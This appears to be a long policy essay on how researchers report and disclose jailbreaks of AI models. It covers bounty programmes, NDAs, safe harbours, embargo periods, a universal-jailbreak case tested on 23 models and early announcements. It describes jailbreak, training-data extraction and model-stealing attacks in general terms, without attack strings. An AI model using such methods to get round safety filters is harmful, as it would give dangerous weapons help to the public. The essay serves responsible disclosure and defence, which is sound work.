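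Anthropic accepts e-mailed reports of jailbreaks that fit neither programme. It excludes jailbreaks from its ordinary bug bounty, but in that bounty's policy, dated May 2026, it asks people to send them to its model bug bounty address. The older disclosure policy gives a user-safety address instead, so a careful reporter might write to both. The e-mail route weakens Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that researchers outside the bounties have no safe way to tell developers about a jailbreak, though they are right that this route comes with few guarantees. Anthropic promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, but both policies exclude jailbreaks from their scope, so it is unclear whether the promise applies to them.

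OpenAI's public safety bounty, which opened in March 2026, excludes jailbreaks too. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and that it can fix in discrete steps. It has no interest in jailbreaks that only make a model swear or repeat facts that anyone can find with a search engine. OpenAI's reasoning, given in the rules for its bug bounty on the platform Bugcrowd, is that safety problems in models are not separate bugs that someone can fix directly, so people should report them on a different form.

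Google takes a similar view. It excludes jailbreaks from its AI bounty and asks people to use the feedback buttons inside its products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those buttons and found that a user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement. Google also has a form for reporting unlawful content, but warns on it that it may not act. Neither option has room to explain the method behind the answer, so Google's staff don't get the details that would help with the reproduction problem the company complains about.

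Meta restricts its bounty to privacy and security problems, such as extracting a model's training data (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities*, 2025). In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still listed Meta among the companies that exclude jailbreaks.

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, also excludes jailbreaks from its bounty, but its published security contact details list its AI safety team's address for reporting them and HackerOne for ordinary security flaws. The company promises on its *Trust & Safety* page to take every report seriously. Barton-Cooper wrote to the safety team's address and received only an automated reply, though one unanswered message cannot show how the company treats reports in general.

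| Route | Jailbreaks it accepts | Top payment | NDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Universal ones that reveal detailed information about biological threats | $35,000 | Yes, and it still applies after a fix |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Nothing | No |
| Anthropic's e-mail addresses | Any | None promised | None mentioned |
| OpenAI's bio bounty | Universal ones that defeat its biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Yes |
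| OpenAI's public safety bounty | Exceptional cases only | Decided case by case | None mentioned |
| Google's in-product feedback | Individual bad answers, with no room for the method | Nothing | None mentioned |
| Meta's bounty | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| SpaceXAI's safety address | Any | None promised | None mentioned |

### What to check before signing an NDA

Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology bounties both require an NDA. Participants in Anthropic's may say that the programme exists and they take part in it. Without permission, they may not reveal the test questions, how the filters work, the names of other participants, or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. The NDA for OpenAI's spring 2026 bounty covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

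Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. If a working jailbreak becomes public before the developer fixes it, criminals can use it. If a list of test questions leaked, attackers would learn what to ask, and a developer's filters could pass the test by recognising the questions. Secrecy may be justified even after a fix, because a filter that blocks the reported wording may miss a close variation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite Anthropic's argument that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. A bounty with an NDA does reduce that temptation.

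The danger of close variations is a reason to keep the method secret, but a poor reason to hide that somebody found a universal jailbreak in March and that the developer took until June to fix it. Under these NDAs, the public may never learn either fact. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the agreements protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. A temporary embargo would also keep the attack from criminals while the developer fixes the problem.

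Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, cannot see why anyone would accept an NDA to tell a company about its own faults, especially when payment is uncertain. Users of the discussion site Hacker News were mostly critical of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, complaining that participants had to stay silent and had no recourse if OpenAI rejected their submission. One wrote that the work was well within their interests but that the NDA was a lot to ask. We can't judge from these comments how many capable people stay away, but the complaint about rejected submissions is serious, because a developer can decide that a jailbreak is too minor to pay for and still forbid the finder to discuss it.

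NDAs cause the most trouble when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Suppose the tester who spent four months on Model A submits the result to the developer's bounty under an agreement like Anthropic's, then discovers that the jailbreak also works on Model B. The tester may now need permission from Model A's developer to warn Model B's developer. If the tester had tried both models first, they could have written to both companies before signing anything.

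Anthropic promises in its ordinary bug bounty policy never to try to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies. That promise is hard to reconcile with the NDA for its jailbreak bounty, which forbids disclosing any jailbreak outside the programme without consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the legal position ambiguous. Before signing, an applicant can ask Anthropic to confirm in writing that the promise also applies to the jailbreak bounty.

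Other points to settle before signing are:

- whether the agreement covers jailbreaks that the researcher found before joining
- whether it covers submissions that the developer rejects
- whether the duty of silence ends, either on a date or after a fix
- whether the researcher may inform governments as well as other developers
- whether the researcher may publish a general account without the attack string
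- what the developer may do with the material

Participants in Anthropic's bounty agree that Anthropic may use, share and publish the data they submit indefinitely, with no further obligation to them. The company could therefore write about a jailbreak that its finder is not allowed to mention. Co-authors should also read the agreement, because one person's signature could block a paper that several people worked on.

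Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a narrower NDA. It would permanently cover harmful answers and full prompts, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or an agreed period had passed. They could also inform governments and any other company whose models were affected. A researcher who cannot get similar terms in writing may never be able to publish what they submit to the bounty.

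### Legal protection for researchers

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules. Under Anthropic's version, researchers must test only to find and report flaws, must avoid harming users, and must not demand payment or threaten to publish irresponsibly. Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher has acted in good faith.

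Anthropic's promise may not cover jailbreaks. Its disclosure policy excludes adversarial testing of its models, though a few lines later Anthropic invites people to e-mail it about jailbreaks. The bug bounty policy of May 2026 has the same gap. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to get harmful answers from a model breaks developers' usage policies, so a researcher may have to admit to breaking the rules to report a problem. The promise is also limited to legal action, so Anthropic could still close the researcher's account.

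Participants in the biology bounty have the clearest permission to test, because Anthropic gives them access to a model specifically for authorised attacks. But the bounty also has the strictest secrecy rules, and researchers who keep their freedom to publish have less assurance that the company approves of what they did. The cyber programme for Fable 5 shows that a developer can invite attacks without an NDA.

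The timing of publication can also affect a researcher's protection. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and only wants to coordinate the date. But it also tells them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until they have its written confirmation, and it sets no deadline for giving that. A researcher who waits months and then publishes without confirmation has broken the policy and may lose the safe harbour that depends on following it. Researchers should propose a date in the first report and word it as a plan, because Anthropic asks for publication plans but does not accept threats or conditions.

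A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. A prosecutor can still bring charges, and another developer can still take action if the researcher tested the same jailbreak on its model. Someone who tests five companies' models needs to read five sets of terms. Anyone who expects to obtain real weapons information should speak to a lawyer before the experiment, since a company's permission does not change whether it is legal to possess or share the results.

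### The Barton-Cooper case

Barton-Cooper found his jailbreak by accident. In August 2025 he was working at MATS, a non-profit that supports AI safety research, on systems to catch AI agents that misbehave in secret. He planned to release some of the code. On the afternoon of 9 September he wondered whether a criminal could misuse part of it, and with small changes he turned that part into a universal jailbreak. Within two or three hours it worked reliably on one model. After about three days he had confirmed that it worked on three of the four leading models he tried, without adjusting it for each one.

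He started reporting it that month. Some developers had no official channel, so he also relied on informal contacts. The official channels had overlapping restrictions, which made it hard for an outsider to coordinate the reports. He sent the message to xAI in October.

He later tested 23 models from seven providers, none of them OpenAI, on 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks. He counted an answer as compliant only if another AI model gave it a perfect score for being specific and helpful. By that standard, the nine most vulnerable models complied with 84% to 100% of the requests. An AI judge can give high scores to wrong answers that sound expert, so a biologist at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed some of the biology answers from Google's and xAI's models. The biologist found gaps and scientific errors, but also extensive actionable detail in especially dangerous areas.

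The results differed greatly between developers and between generations of models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, complied with every request, while three newer Anthropic models complied with none. Without extended reasoning, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with about 96% of the requests, and the later Gemini 3.1 Pro with 34%. Barton-Cooper says some developers have fixed the problem and others have kept releasing new models without addressing it.

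It is harder to tell what his reports achieved. Grok 4 was among the easiest models to jailbreak when he first tested it in autumn 2025, but in later tests the Grok models were much more resistant. xAI may have acted on his report without telling him, or improved its safeguards for other reasons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies fear lawsuits, and they support this by noting that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though it later retreated from that position. This is evidence that OpenAI worries about lawsuits, but only weak evidence about why xAI did not reply. A researcher who gets no answer has to test the jailbreak again to learn whether it still works, and has no way to learn whether a fix is coming.

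In 2026 Barton-Cooper published his results and a redacted account of the jailbreak that left out the prompt. Affected developers and government AI safety institutes can request the unredacted version by giving their name, organisation and intended use. He had already sent the full prompt to the affected developers he could reach, and he offered it to the rest. He was unsure how much detail was safe to share, and he thinks that an independent researcher having to decide this alone is a sign of a broken system.

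An established organisation may not get much better results. Gleave reports that, even with FAR.AI's industry contacts, companies listen to its findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetable for fixes and do not guarantee that they will act.

### Reaching several developers at once

Before reporting a jailbreak, the researcher should test it on as many companies' models as the rules and the budget allow, since an affected developer who isn't notified will learn about the problem from the paper. When a flaw affects several AI services, Anthropic asks researchers to send each company a separate report. It makes sense to send the reports on the same day, with the same proposed publication date and a list of the other recipients, so that the developers have equal time to prepare and can contact one another.

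Anthropic has also reported an attack itself, briefing rival developers on many-shot jailbreaking before it published its paper in April 2024. This is fairly easy for an AI company because its staff are likely to know their counterparts at other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also used personal contacts to get findings to the right teams, but they point out that most researchers have no such contacts.

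A report to one member of the Frontier Model Forum, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, may reach the others under the forum's sharing agreement, but an outside researcher cannot check whether it did. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish figures on how much its members use the agreement. Until it does, a researcher should not assume that reporting to one member notifies them all.

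FLARE-AI is a free, open-source reporting tool that gives outsiders something closer to a shared channel. Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and three other American universities released it in July 2026. It sends reports of AI flaws into the coordination process at CERT/CC, which can contact several companies about one finding. Because CERT/CC is independent and also holds the report, no developer can bury it. But the tool is new, and it works only if the developers respond, so a researcher with an urgent finding would do well to report directly to them too.

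In September 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the UK AI Security Institute published principles for programmes that collect reports of ways around AI safeguards. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a clearinghouse. Before relying on it, a researcher should check that it takes jailbreak reports from individuals and passes them to every affected developer.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would do both. It would accept reports all year from researchers whose identity it had checked, and grade the reports by a common standard with help from outside specialists. It would then notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. When the embargo ended, it would pay the finder a bounty from a fund supported by developers and help them publish with credit. It would also publish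 statistics on how often researchers found jailbreaks in each model, how severe the jailbreaks were and how long they took to fix.

This would spare researchers most of the work that Barton-Cooper did himself, and developers would no longer be the only judges of their own products. But developers would pay for the body that graded them and could withdraw if they disliked the grades. The clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models in one place, so a single theft could expose all of them. It could reduce this risk by deleting attack strings once the affected companies had received them, but it then couldn't check for itself whether a repair had worked.

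## How long to wait before publishing

A publication date gives a developer time to fix a jailbreak before attackers can read about it. It also gives the developer a reason to hurry, since a developer with no deadline can put off the repair until it is convenient.

Google (2010) gave a different reason for a limit when it proposed 60 days for critical software flaws. It said the limit was meant to protect users, not to punish slow vendors, because after a certain time users were better off knowing enough to protect themselves, for example by switching off the affected service. A company that runs a customer-service assistant on a vulnerable model could also protect itself, by adding its own filter or changing models. But most of a jailbreak's potential victims have no such option. If a criminal plans an attack with a jailbroken model's help, the target can't act on the news, and benefits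 from a deadline only if it makes the developer act sooner.

### The periods in use

The usual wait for software is 90 days, which Project Zero adopted in 2014 but is now moving away from. From 2021 it also gave users 30 days to install a patch before it published the details. In the examples in Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a patch on day 47 led to publication on day 77, and a patch on day 83 led to publication on day 113. A vendor that missed day 90 lost the extra 30 days unless it had asked for a short grace period.

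In November 2026 Project Zero replaced this with a single date that applies whether or not a patch exists. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the wait stays at 90 days for now but will fall to 60 and then 30. While it is 90 days, the new rule gives fast vendors more time before publication than the old one did. A vendor that patches on day 47 keeps the details private for 13 days longer, but one that patches on day 83 loses 23 days.

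Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Anthropic announced shorter deadlines three days after Project Zero did. Anthropic's deadlines apply to flaws it finds in other people's software. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the most serious flaws have the shortest deadline, and the wait ends early if a patch appears. Even then, Anthropic generally holds back the full technical details for another 30 days.

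These deadlines do not cover jailbreaks that outsiders report to Anthropic, but researchers can still cite them when negotiating. A researcher who proposes 45 days is asking no more of Anthropic than it will soon ask of volunteers who maintain free software. Anthropic could fairly answer that retraining a filter takes longer than correcting a line of code.

OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) takes the opposite approach to flaws the company finds in other people's software. It leaves the disclosure date open by default, because OpenAI expects its models to find complex flaws that take longer to repair. The company keeps the right to publish when it sees a public interest in doing so.

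The shortest limit comes from open-source software, where flaws reported to the Openwall security mailing lists can be embargoed for at most 14 days, according to Dahlman (2026) in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. In the same discussion, Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, says the maximum for those projects is 90 days.

| Who sets the period | What it covers | Wait before publication |
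|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | Flaws it finds in vendors' products | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic | Flaws it finds in other people's software | 90 days; for reports from 1 January 2027, 30 days if critical or high severity and 45 otherwise |
| OpenAI | Flaws it finds in other people's software | No fixed period |
| Openwall lists | Flaws that people report to the lists | 14 days at most |
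| Stanley's projects | Flaws that people report to the projects | 90 days at most |

### How long AI researchers have waited

These periods were not designed for jailbreaks, but some AI researchers have adopted the 90-day one. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) got ChatGPT to output passages from its training data. They discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and gave the company until 28 November, 90 days later, to fix it. By then the flaw had existed for at least 140 days.

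In early August, within the first 50 of those days and before OpenAI knew about the problem, several other researchers found the same underlying exploit, and at least one posted about it on Twitter. Like Nasr and colleagues at first, they did not realise that the model was reproducing its training data. The exploit was therefore already public, and the embargo protected only the explanation of why it mattered. A researcher may need several weeks to understand a finding, but could send the developer a short warning during that time.

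Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered one layer of several commercial models through the interface paying customers use. They told every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several others that a variation of the attack might affect. They got OpenAI's approval before extracting the layer from its models, and deleted the data afterwards. They published in March 2024, after both OpenAI and Google had changed their interfaces in ways that made the attack harder or more expensive but did not fully prevent it.

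Some waits are much longer. 0DIN, which Mozilla founded in 2024, received one jailbreak report on 13 March 2025 and published it 218 days later, on 17 October, according to 0DIN's own entry. On 24 August 2026, 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* listed 92 public reports and 767 hidden ones, so about 11% were public. Some of the hidden reports may have been recent, and outsiders can't tell from the counts how many will ever be published.

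0DIN also sells its customers "hundreds of days" of early access to the reports. This may help companies that need to protect their own services, but it also gives 0DIN a commercial reason to prefer long embargoes, because early access is worth more the longer a report stays private. Before submitting a jailbreak to a service like this, the finder should ask who will see it during the embargo and on what date the embargo ends.

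### Whether deadlines speed up repairs

Vendors seem to work to their deadlines. *SoK* (2026), a review of how AI has changed the search for software flaws, includes a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors a 120-day deadline. For flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, though this is based on only 28 cases.

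Medians just under 120 days could arise because vendors schedule their work around the deadline or because the repairs take about that long. We can't tell which from this sample, because it has no comparison group of vendors without a deadline and leaves out flaws that nobody fixed. Google's Chrome browser team fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026, which suggests that a well-staffed vendor can work much faster than the Zero Day Initiative requires.

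Project Zero's record is consistent with deadlines working. By 2020, vendors were resolving 97.7% of its reports within 90 days, according to a Project Zero post quoted in Security Magazine. But its reports are also few, carefully prepared and backed by a famous team, all of which would make vendors act faster even without a deadline.

Vendors fix a far smaller share of flaws when reports arrive in bulk, and a deadline does not give them the staff to fix more. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Many of the other reports may have been too recent for the flaws to have been fixed. Still, *SoK* found similar rates before language models were finding flaws, with maintainers fixing between 5% and 26% of the flaws that outsiders reported in bulk.

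AI developers are more like the Chrome team than like volunteers overwhelmed with reports, because they have paid staff and a single well-documented jailbreak doesn't take long to read. They can also work quickly under pressure. In June 2026, while Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic trained and tested a filter against the Amazon technique in less than three weeks. But that technique was narrow and the pressure was extreme, and fixing a universal jailbreak could take much longer. The evidence from software is a good reason to set a date, but researchers can't use it to determine how many days a particular jailbreak will take to fix.

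A researcher can publish an attack on a hosted model soon after the fix, as long as the fix also stops close variations of the attack and every other affected developer has had time to act. Project Zero allows an extra month for users to install a patch, but users of a hosted model have nothing to install.

### The chance that somebody else finds it

During an embargo, an attacker may find the same jailbreak independently. Waiting does little harm if this is unlikely, but otherwise the public may be exposed for the whole embargo without knowing it.

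Some recent evidence suggests that software researchers are independently finding the same flaws more often. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says that the company's bounty programme receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as it did in 2023, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how much the total number of reports has grown. The security firm VulnCheck found several cases in Anthropic's public records in which a patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report. It also mentions an OpenSSL flaw that another company, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic says that it is seeing more rediscovery but gives no rate.

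The rediscovery rate could be higher for jailbreaks, because anyone with an account can look for them and many people combine the same public techniques. It could also be very low for a jailbreak that took a specialist four months to find. But an attacker can use any jailbreak that unlocks the same output. If ten others would work just as well, keeping the first one private protects people less than you would expect from the rediscovery rate alone.

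A simple calculation shows how much the rate matters. Suppose that others find the attack independently at a constant average rate of *r* times a year. The chance that at least one of them finds it within *T* days is

1 − exp(−*rT*/365)

where exp is the exponential function. The table uses two rates, both of which are assumptions. At *r* = 0.15, somebody finds the attack about once every seven years on average, and at *r* = 2, about once every six months.

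| Length of the wait | Chance of rediscovery at *r* = 0.15 | Chance of rediscovery at *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.6% | 7% |
| 30 days | 1.2% | 15% |
| 42 days | 1.7% | 21% |
| 90 days | 3.6% | 39% |
| 218 days | 8.6% | 70% |

The 42-day row matches the six-week notice for Boundary Point Jailbreaking, and the 218-day row matches the 0DIN report. At the lower rate, waiting 90 days instead of 42 adds about two percentage points to the risk, so there is little reason not to give the developer the extra time. At the higher rate, the same extension adds about 18 points.

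Even a high rediscovery rate does not by itself justify publishing an unfixed attack. Suppose that *r* = 2, that nobody else seems to have found the jailbreak by day 42, and that the developer expects to fix it on day 80. The chance that somebody else finds it in those 38 days is about 19%, whereas publishing the full method on day 42 would give it to every attacker who reads the paper. A high rate is a better reason to make the developer fix the flaw quickly than to release the details before the fix.

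The formula leaves out a lot:

- It treats all finders alike, though a second researcher who reports the jailbreak does no harm and a criminal may do a great deal.
- It assumes a constant rate, but the rate could jump when a better search tool comes out, or when the finder makes a statement during the wait that hints at where to look.
- It assumes that finders work independently. A hundred people who use the same AI tool may all find the jailbreak in the same week, or all miss it.
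- It ignores leaks from the people who already know.
- It starts the clock at zero, though somebody may have found the jailbreak before the researcher did.

### The 2026 argument that embargoes are futile

In late April 2026, Stanley's projects were receiving a flood of reports from people using language models to look for flaws. In his opening message to the Openwall list, Stanley wrote that he was tempted to assume that anyone could easily rediscover a flaw found this way, and to stop embargoing such flaws.

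Stanley gave more reasons the next day. Managing so many reports in private was causing accidents that broke embargoes. Developers were also pasting confidential reports into public chatbots to help them write fixes, and the companies behind the chatbots might train on that text. He argued that many more people could help with the fixes if the projects made each report public immediately.

Dahlman replied that it depends on how much the search cost. A flaw found with a small free model on a home computer is easy to rediscover, unlike one that took Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing to find. He also argued that language models have made flaws easier to find but not equally easy to fix, since the code they write is still often insecure, so dropping the embargo would create more emergencies without getting more flaws fixed. Stanley passed on further objections from colleagues,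 who said that some business contracts forbid AI companies to train on customers' text, and that new data took about six months to reach a public model anyway, which is longer than a 90-day embargo.

Stanley decided to keep embargoes but avoid unnecessary ones. Walton (2026) replied in May, citing Anthropic's advice that AI can also sort reports, remove duplicates and draft patches. Walton added that projects would need thorough tests to catch mistakes. Results so far vary with who receives the report. In 2026, when a report credited an AI system with finding a bug, the Chrome team fixed it in 16 to 26 days, faster than it fixed other bugs.

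In November, Project Zero and Anthropic shortened their embargoes, accepting part of the argument for dropping them. Project Zero said that attackers are now more likely to find a flaw during the embargo and can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. It was also finding several flaws a week in products where it had once found a few a year, so it no longer had time to negotiate over each one. Vendors warned that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws, make them fix Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones, or lead some of them to give up. Project Zero phased in the shorter deadlines partly because of these warnings, and still sees some short-term value in keeping flaws secret.

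Security researchers disagree about 30-day patch deadlines. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Marcus Hutchins predicts that maintainers will burn out and give up. Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero answers that volunteer projects fixed every flaw her team reported in 2026 in less than 30 days, except for one that took 31. But her team's reports are unusually good, and Hutchins is worried about the total number of reports that maintainers receive from everyone.

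Experts also disagree about whether attackers have become faster. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its first known exploit fell from 771 days for 2018 to zero for 2025 and 2026. *SoK*, published a few months later, finds no noticeable shortening. The fall to zero probably exaggerates the trend because the median includes only flaws that have been exploited. A flaw disclosed in 2025 that attackers will take 771 days to exploit is not in the data yet.

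The case for dropping embargoes is weaker for jailbreaks of hosted models. Outsiders have no access to the model's internals, so publishing the report doesn't bring in volunteers to help fix it. A fix also reveals less about the flaw, because attackers cannot download the new filter and compare it with the old one. But if a paper contains the attack string, readers can use it immediately.

Dahlman's question about how hard an attack is to find does apply to jailbreaks. A researcher who found one in an evening with a cheap, widely available tool should assume that others will too, and should ask for a short wait. One who spent four months on it can give the developer longer. Stanley's worry about chatbots also applies, since researchers who ask one company's chatbot to help write up an attack on another company's model have shared the attack with a third party. Using a model that runs on their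 own computer is safer.

### When to shorten or extend the wait

The usual reason to shorten the wait is that attackers are already using the flaw. In such cases, Google supports publication after seven days, because attackers compromise more devices and accounts each day and a week should give the vendor time to at least publish advice. Anthropic also aims for seven days and may add another seven if the maintainer is working on a fix. Someone who has reported a jailbreak can ask the developer to check its logs for misuse. If the developer confirms misuse but does not act, the person who reported it can publish a warning that leaves out the method.

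Waiting also loses most of its purpose if somebody else publishes the details. Project Zero may then release its own details immediately. A jailbreak researcher should compare the published attack with their own before doing the same, because a vague post does less damage than a full paper.

It is harder to decide whether severe flaws should have shorter deadlines. Anthropic gives vendors less time to fix serious flaws, while Project Zero does not consider severity. The Project Zero team argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* that severity affects how much a flaw harms users but not how likely attackers are to find it. Both approaches assume that users can act on the published details, or that vendors will hurry to avoid embarrassment. A short repair deadline makes sense for a jailbreak that yields instructions for a biological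 weapon, but publishing the method when the deadline passes does not. The researcher can give the developer an early date for a public statement that the jailbreak exists, and release the method only after the jailbreak is fixed.

An extension is reasonable when the developer can say what the fix is and when it will be ready. Google Project Zero (2019) introduced its 14-day extension after cases where a vendor's monthly update was due two days after the deadline. It has since dropped the extension because it has too many reports to negotiate over, but a researcher with one jailbreak does not have that problem. If several developers are affected and one needs longer, the researcher has to weigh the safety of that developer's users against the delay for everyone else. The researcher could publish on the agreed date but leave out the slow developer's name and anything that works on its model.

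Two weeks is a sensible length for a first extension. A second one should require evidence of progress, such as a test version of the filter that the researcher can try to break. If the developer only asks for more time, the researcher cannot tell whether the repair is difficult or is being neglected.

### When the developer never answers, or no fix is possible

Under its new policy, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator if a maintainer has not replied within 15 days, and to publish when the original deadline expires. Researchers can treat AI developers the same way. They can write again after a week, try any other address the company lists, and take the report to CERT/CC after 15 days. Longpre and colleagues found that few of the AI researchers they spoke to had heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC.

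A developer's silence should not extend the wait, or a developer could prevent publication by ignoring its e-mail. Shortly before the deadline, the researcher should test the jailbreak again, in case the developer has fixed it without replying. If the jailbreak still works, the researcher can publish the result, give the dates of the reports, say that the developer did not reply, and decide separately how much of the method to include.

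With an open-weight model, waiting can only give companies that build services on it time to add filters or switch models. Thirty days may be enough for that if the researcher or the developer can reach those companies privately. If nobody knows who the companies are, they will learn about the problem from the announcement, so a long delay does not help them. Project Zero still allows extra time for hardware flaws on rare occasions, as it did for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. It also asks every vendor to plan for protections other than a patch.

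When the developer of a hosted model says it cannot fix a jailbreak, it may only mean that it cannot do so without refusing more harmless requests. The researcher can then ask for a partial measure, such as limiting the affected feature to customers whose identity the developer has checked. Making the attack much more expensive may be enough, as it was for the stolen model layer. If the jailbreak gives real help with weapons and nothing makes it harder to use, no waiting period will make the method safe to publish.

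## Announcing an attack before its paper is available

A researcher who has promised a developer not to disclose a jailbreak method for 90 days can still tell the public in the first week that the jailbreak exists. The announcement can be one line naming a product and a date, or a press campaign with a logo. The researcher has to decide how much to reveal, and readers must judge how credible the claim is without seeing the evidence.

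### Why the news gets ahead of the paper

Often the paper exists but the developer wants more time. The researchers behind EFAIL, a set of flaws in encrypted e-mail, planned to publish in April 2018 but moved the date to 15 May, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Was the Efail disclosure horribly screwed up?* Peer review takes even longer. The team presented its paper at a conference on 16 August, three months after the text became public, according to a University of Fribourg essay on the case.

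A paper may come out after its attack is announced because an employer insists on approving the text, a co-author's NDA forbids publication, or arXiv's moderators hold the preprint. Researchers also cause the delay themselves when they save the details for a conference talk or announce a result early to show that they were first. Schneier on Security's *E-Mail Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* says that publicity motivates corporate security researchers and publication credentials motivate academic ones.

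Courts have also stopped researchers from publishing. In August 2008, a US federal judge ordered three MIT students to cancel a talk on flaws in the fare cards of Boston's transit authority, which had sued them. The order barred them from disclosing their findings for ten days, according to a news item that accompanied Edge (2008), *Details of the DNS flaw revealed*.

An English court delayed the publication of *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* by two years. Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Barış Ege had found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a chip in the immobilisers that stop thieves from starting a car without its key. They told the chip's maker in November 2012 and planned to present the paper at the USENIX Security conference in August 2013. Volkswagen, which sold cars with the chip, asked for an injunction, and the High Court granted a temporary one on 25 June 2013. The paper came out in August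 2015, after the researchers had removed one sentence. But the court's judgment was public and named the chip, so it effectively announced the attack while the researchers weren't free to publish the paper. Thieves could learn from the judgment which component to study, while drivers had no paper to help them assess the danger.

### Arguments for and against an early announcement

An early warning is most useful when the people who hear it can act on it. A company that runs a customer-service assistant on a vulnerable model can restrict what the assistant can access, even without knowing how the jailbreak works. The announcement also puts pressure on the developer, because outsiders can see how long it takes to respond. It also secures credit for the researcher, who then has less reason to rush the paper out ahead of a rival.

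The main argument against announcing an attack early is that nobody can check the claim before the paper is out, so users may give up a product that is safe enough or ignore a warning that deserved attention. An announcement can also help attackers. If the bakery's customers hear that somebody has got the cake recipe out of the chat assistant, they know it can be done, and some of them will try harder. If they also hear that it took one short message, they know to try short messages.

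Schneier on Security's *What "Efail" Tells Us About Email Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* argues that it is best for security if researchers announce a flaw when vendors announce their patches. An advance announcement at least partly gives up that shared timing. The two best-known cases from software security turned out differently, largely because users had a patch in only one of them.

### Kaminsky's DNS flaw, 2008

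Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which converts names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. An attacker could use the flaw to send visitors to a fake copy of a real website. On 8 July 2008 Kaminsky announced that the flaw existed, and many vendors released coordinated patches. He asked other researchers not to speculate about it in public. According to CircleID, the plan was to keep the details secret for 30 days while administrators installed the patches. He would then explain the flaw at the Black Hat conference on 6 August.

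The details stayed secret for 13 days. On 21 July Halvar Flake, who ran a security firm called Zynamics, posted a guess on his blog. techpartner.news' *Major DNS flaw revealed* quotes him as saying that he had done almost no work on network protocols and had little hope of being right. Another firm, Matasano, then confirmed the guess on its blog. Kaminsky had told Matasano's Thomas Ptacek about the flaw in confidence, to help get systems patched. Matasano took the post down and Ptacek apologised the same day, as eWeek reports. But natron (2008), in *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?*, told a public mailing list that afternoon that a feed reader had saved the post. natron thought that Flake's guess was close but incomplete, and that Matasano had supplied the missing details.

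Edge estimated that the flaw had gone undetected for around 25 years, yet an outsider came close to working it out within two weeks of the announcement. This is good evidence that an announcement can speed up rediscovery, but we can't tell how much of the effect came from Kaminsky's words, because the patches were also public and anyone could study what they changed.

The early announcement may still have been worthwhile, because administrators had 13 days to install a patch before the details came out. The patch made the attack harder but not impossible. Edge describes an experiment in which a programmer defeated a patched server in under ten hours over a fast local network.

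Everyone who knows an embargoed method should refuse to comment on any guess, right or wrong. When Matasano confirmed a guess, attackers learned which of many theories to work on. Denials can reveal nearly as much, because someone who denies nine wrong guesses and stays silent on the tenth has revealed that the tenth is right. If a remark relayed by Dark Reading is accurate, even Kaminsky gave a little away by saying that Flake was "close".

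### EFAIL, 2018

Sebastian Schinzel, a professor at the Münster University of Applied Sciences, announced EFAIL on Twitter when users had no patch for it. He said that his team had found critical flaws in two e-mail encryption systems, PGP and S/MIME, that no reliable fix existed, and that the details would follow. TechTarget gives the time as 8 a.m. in Germany on Monday 14 May 2018. The University of Fribourg gives 11 p.m. on 13 May, also in Germany, but this is probably the same moment in California time.

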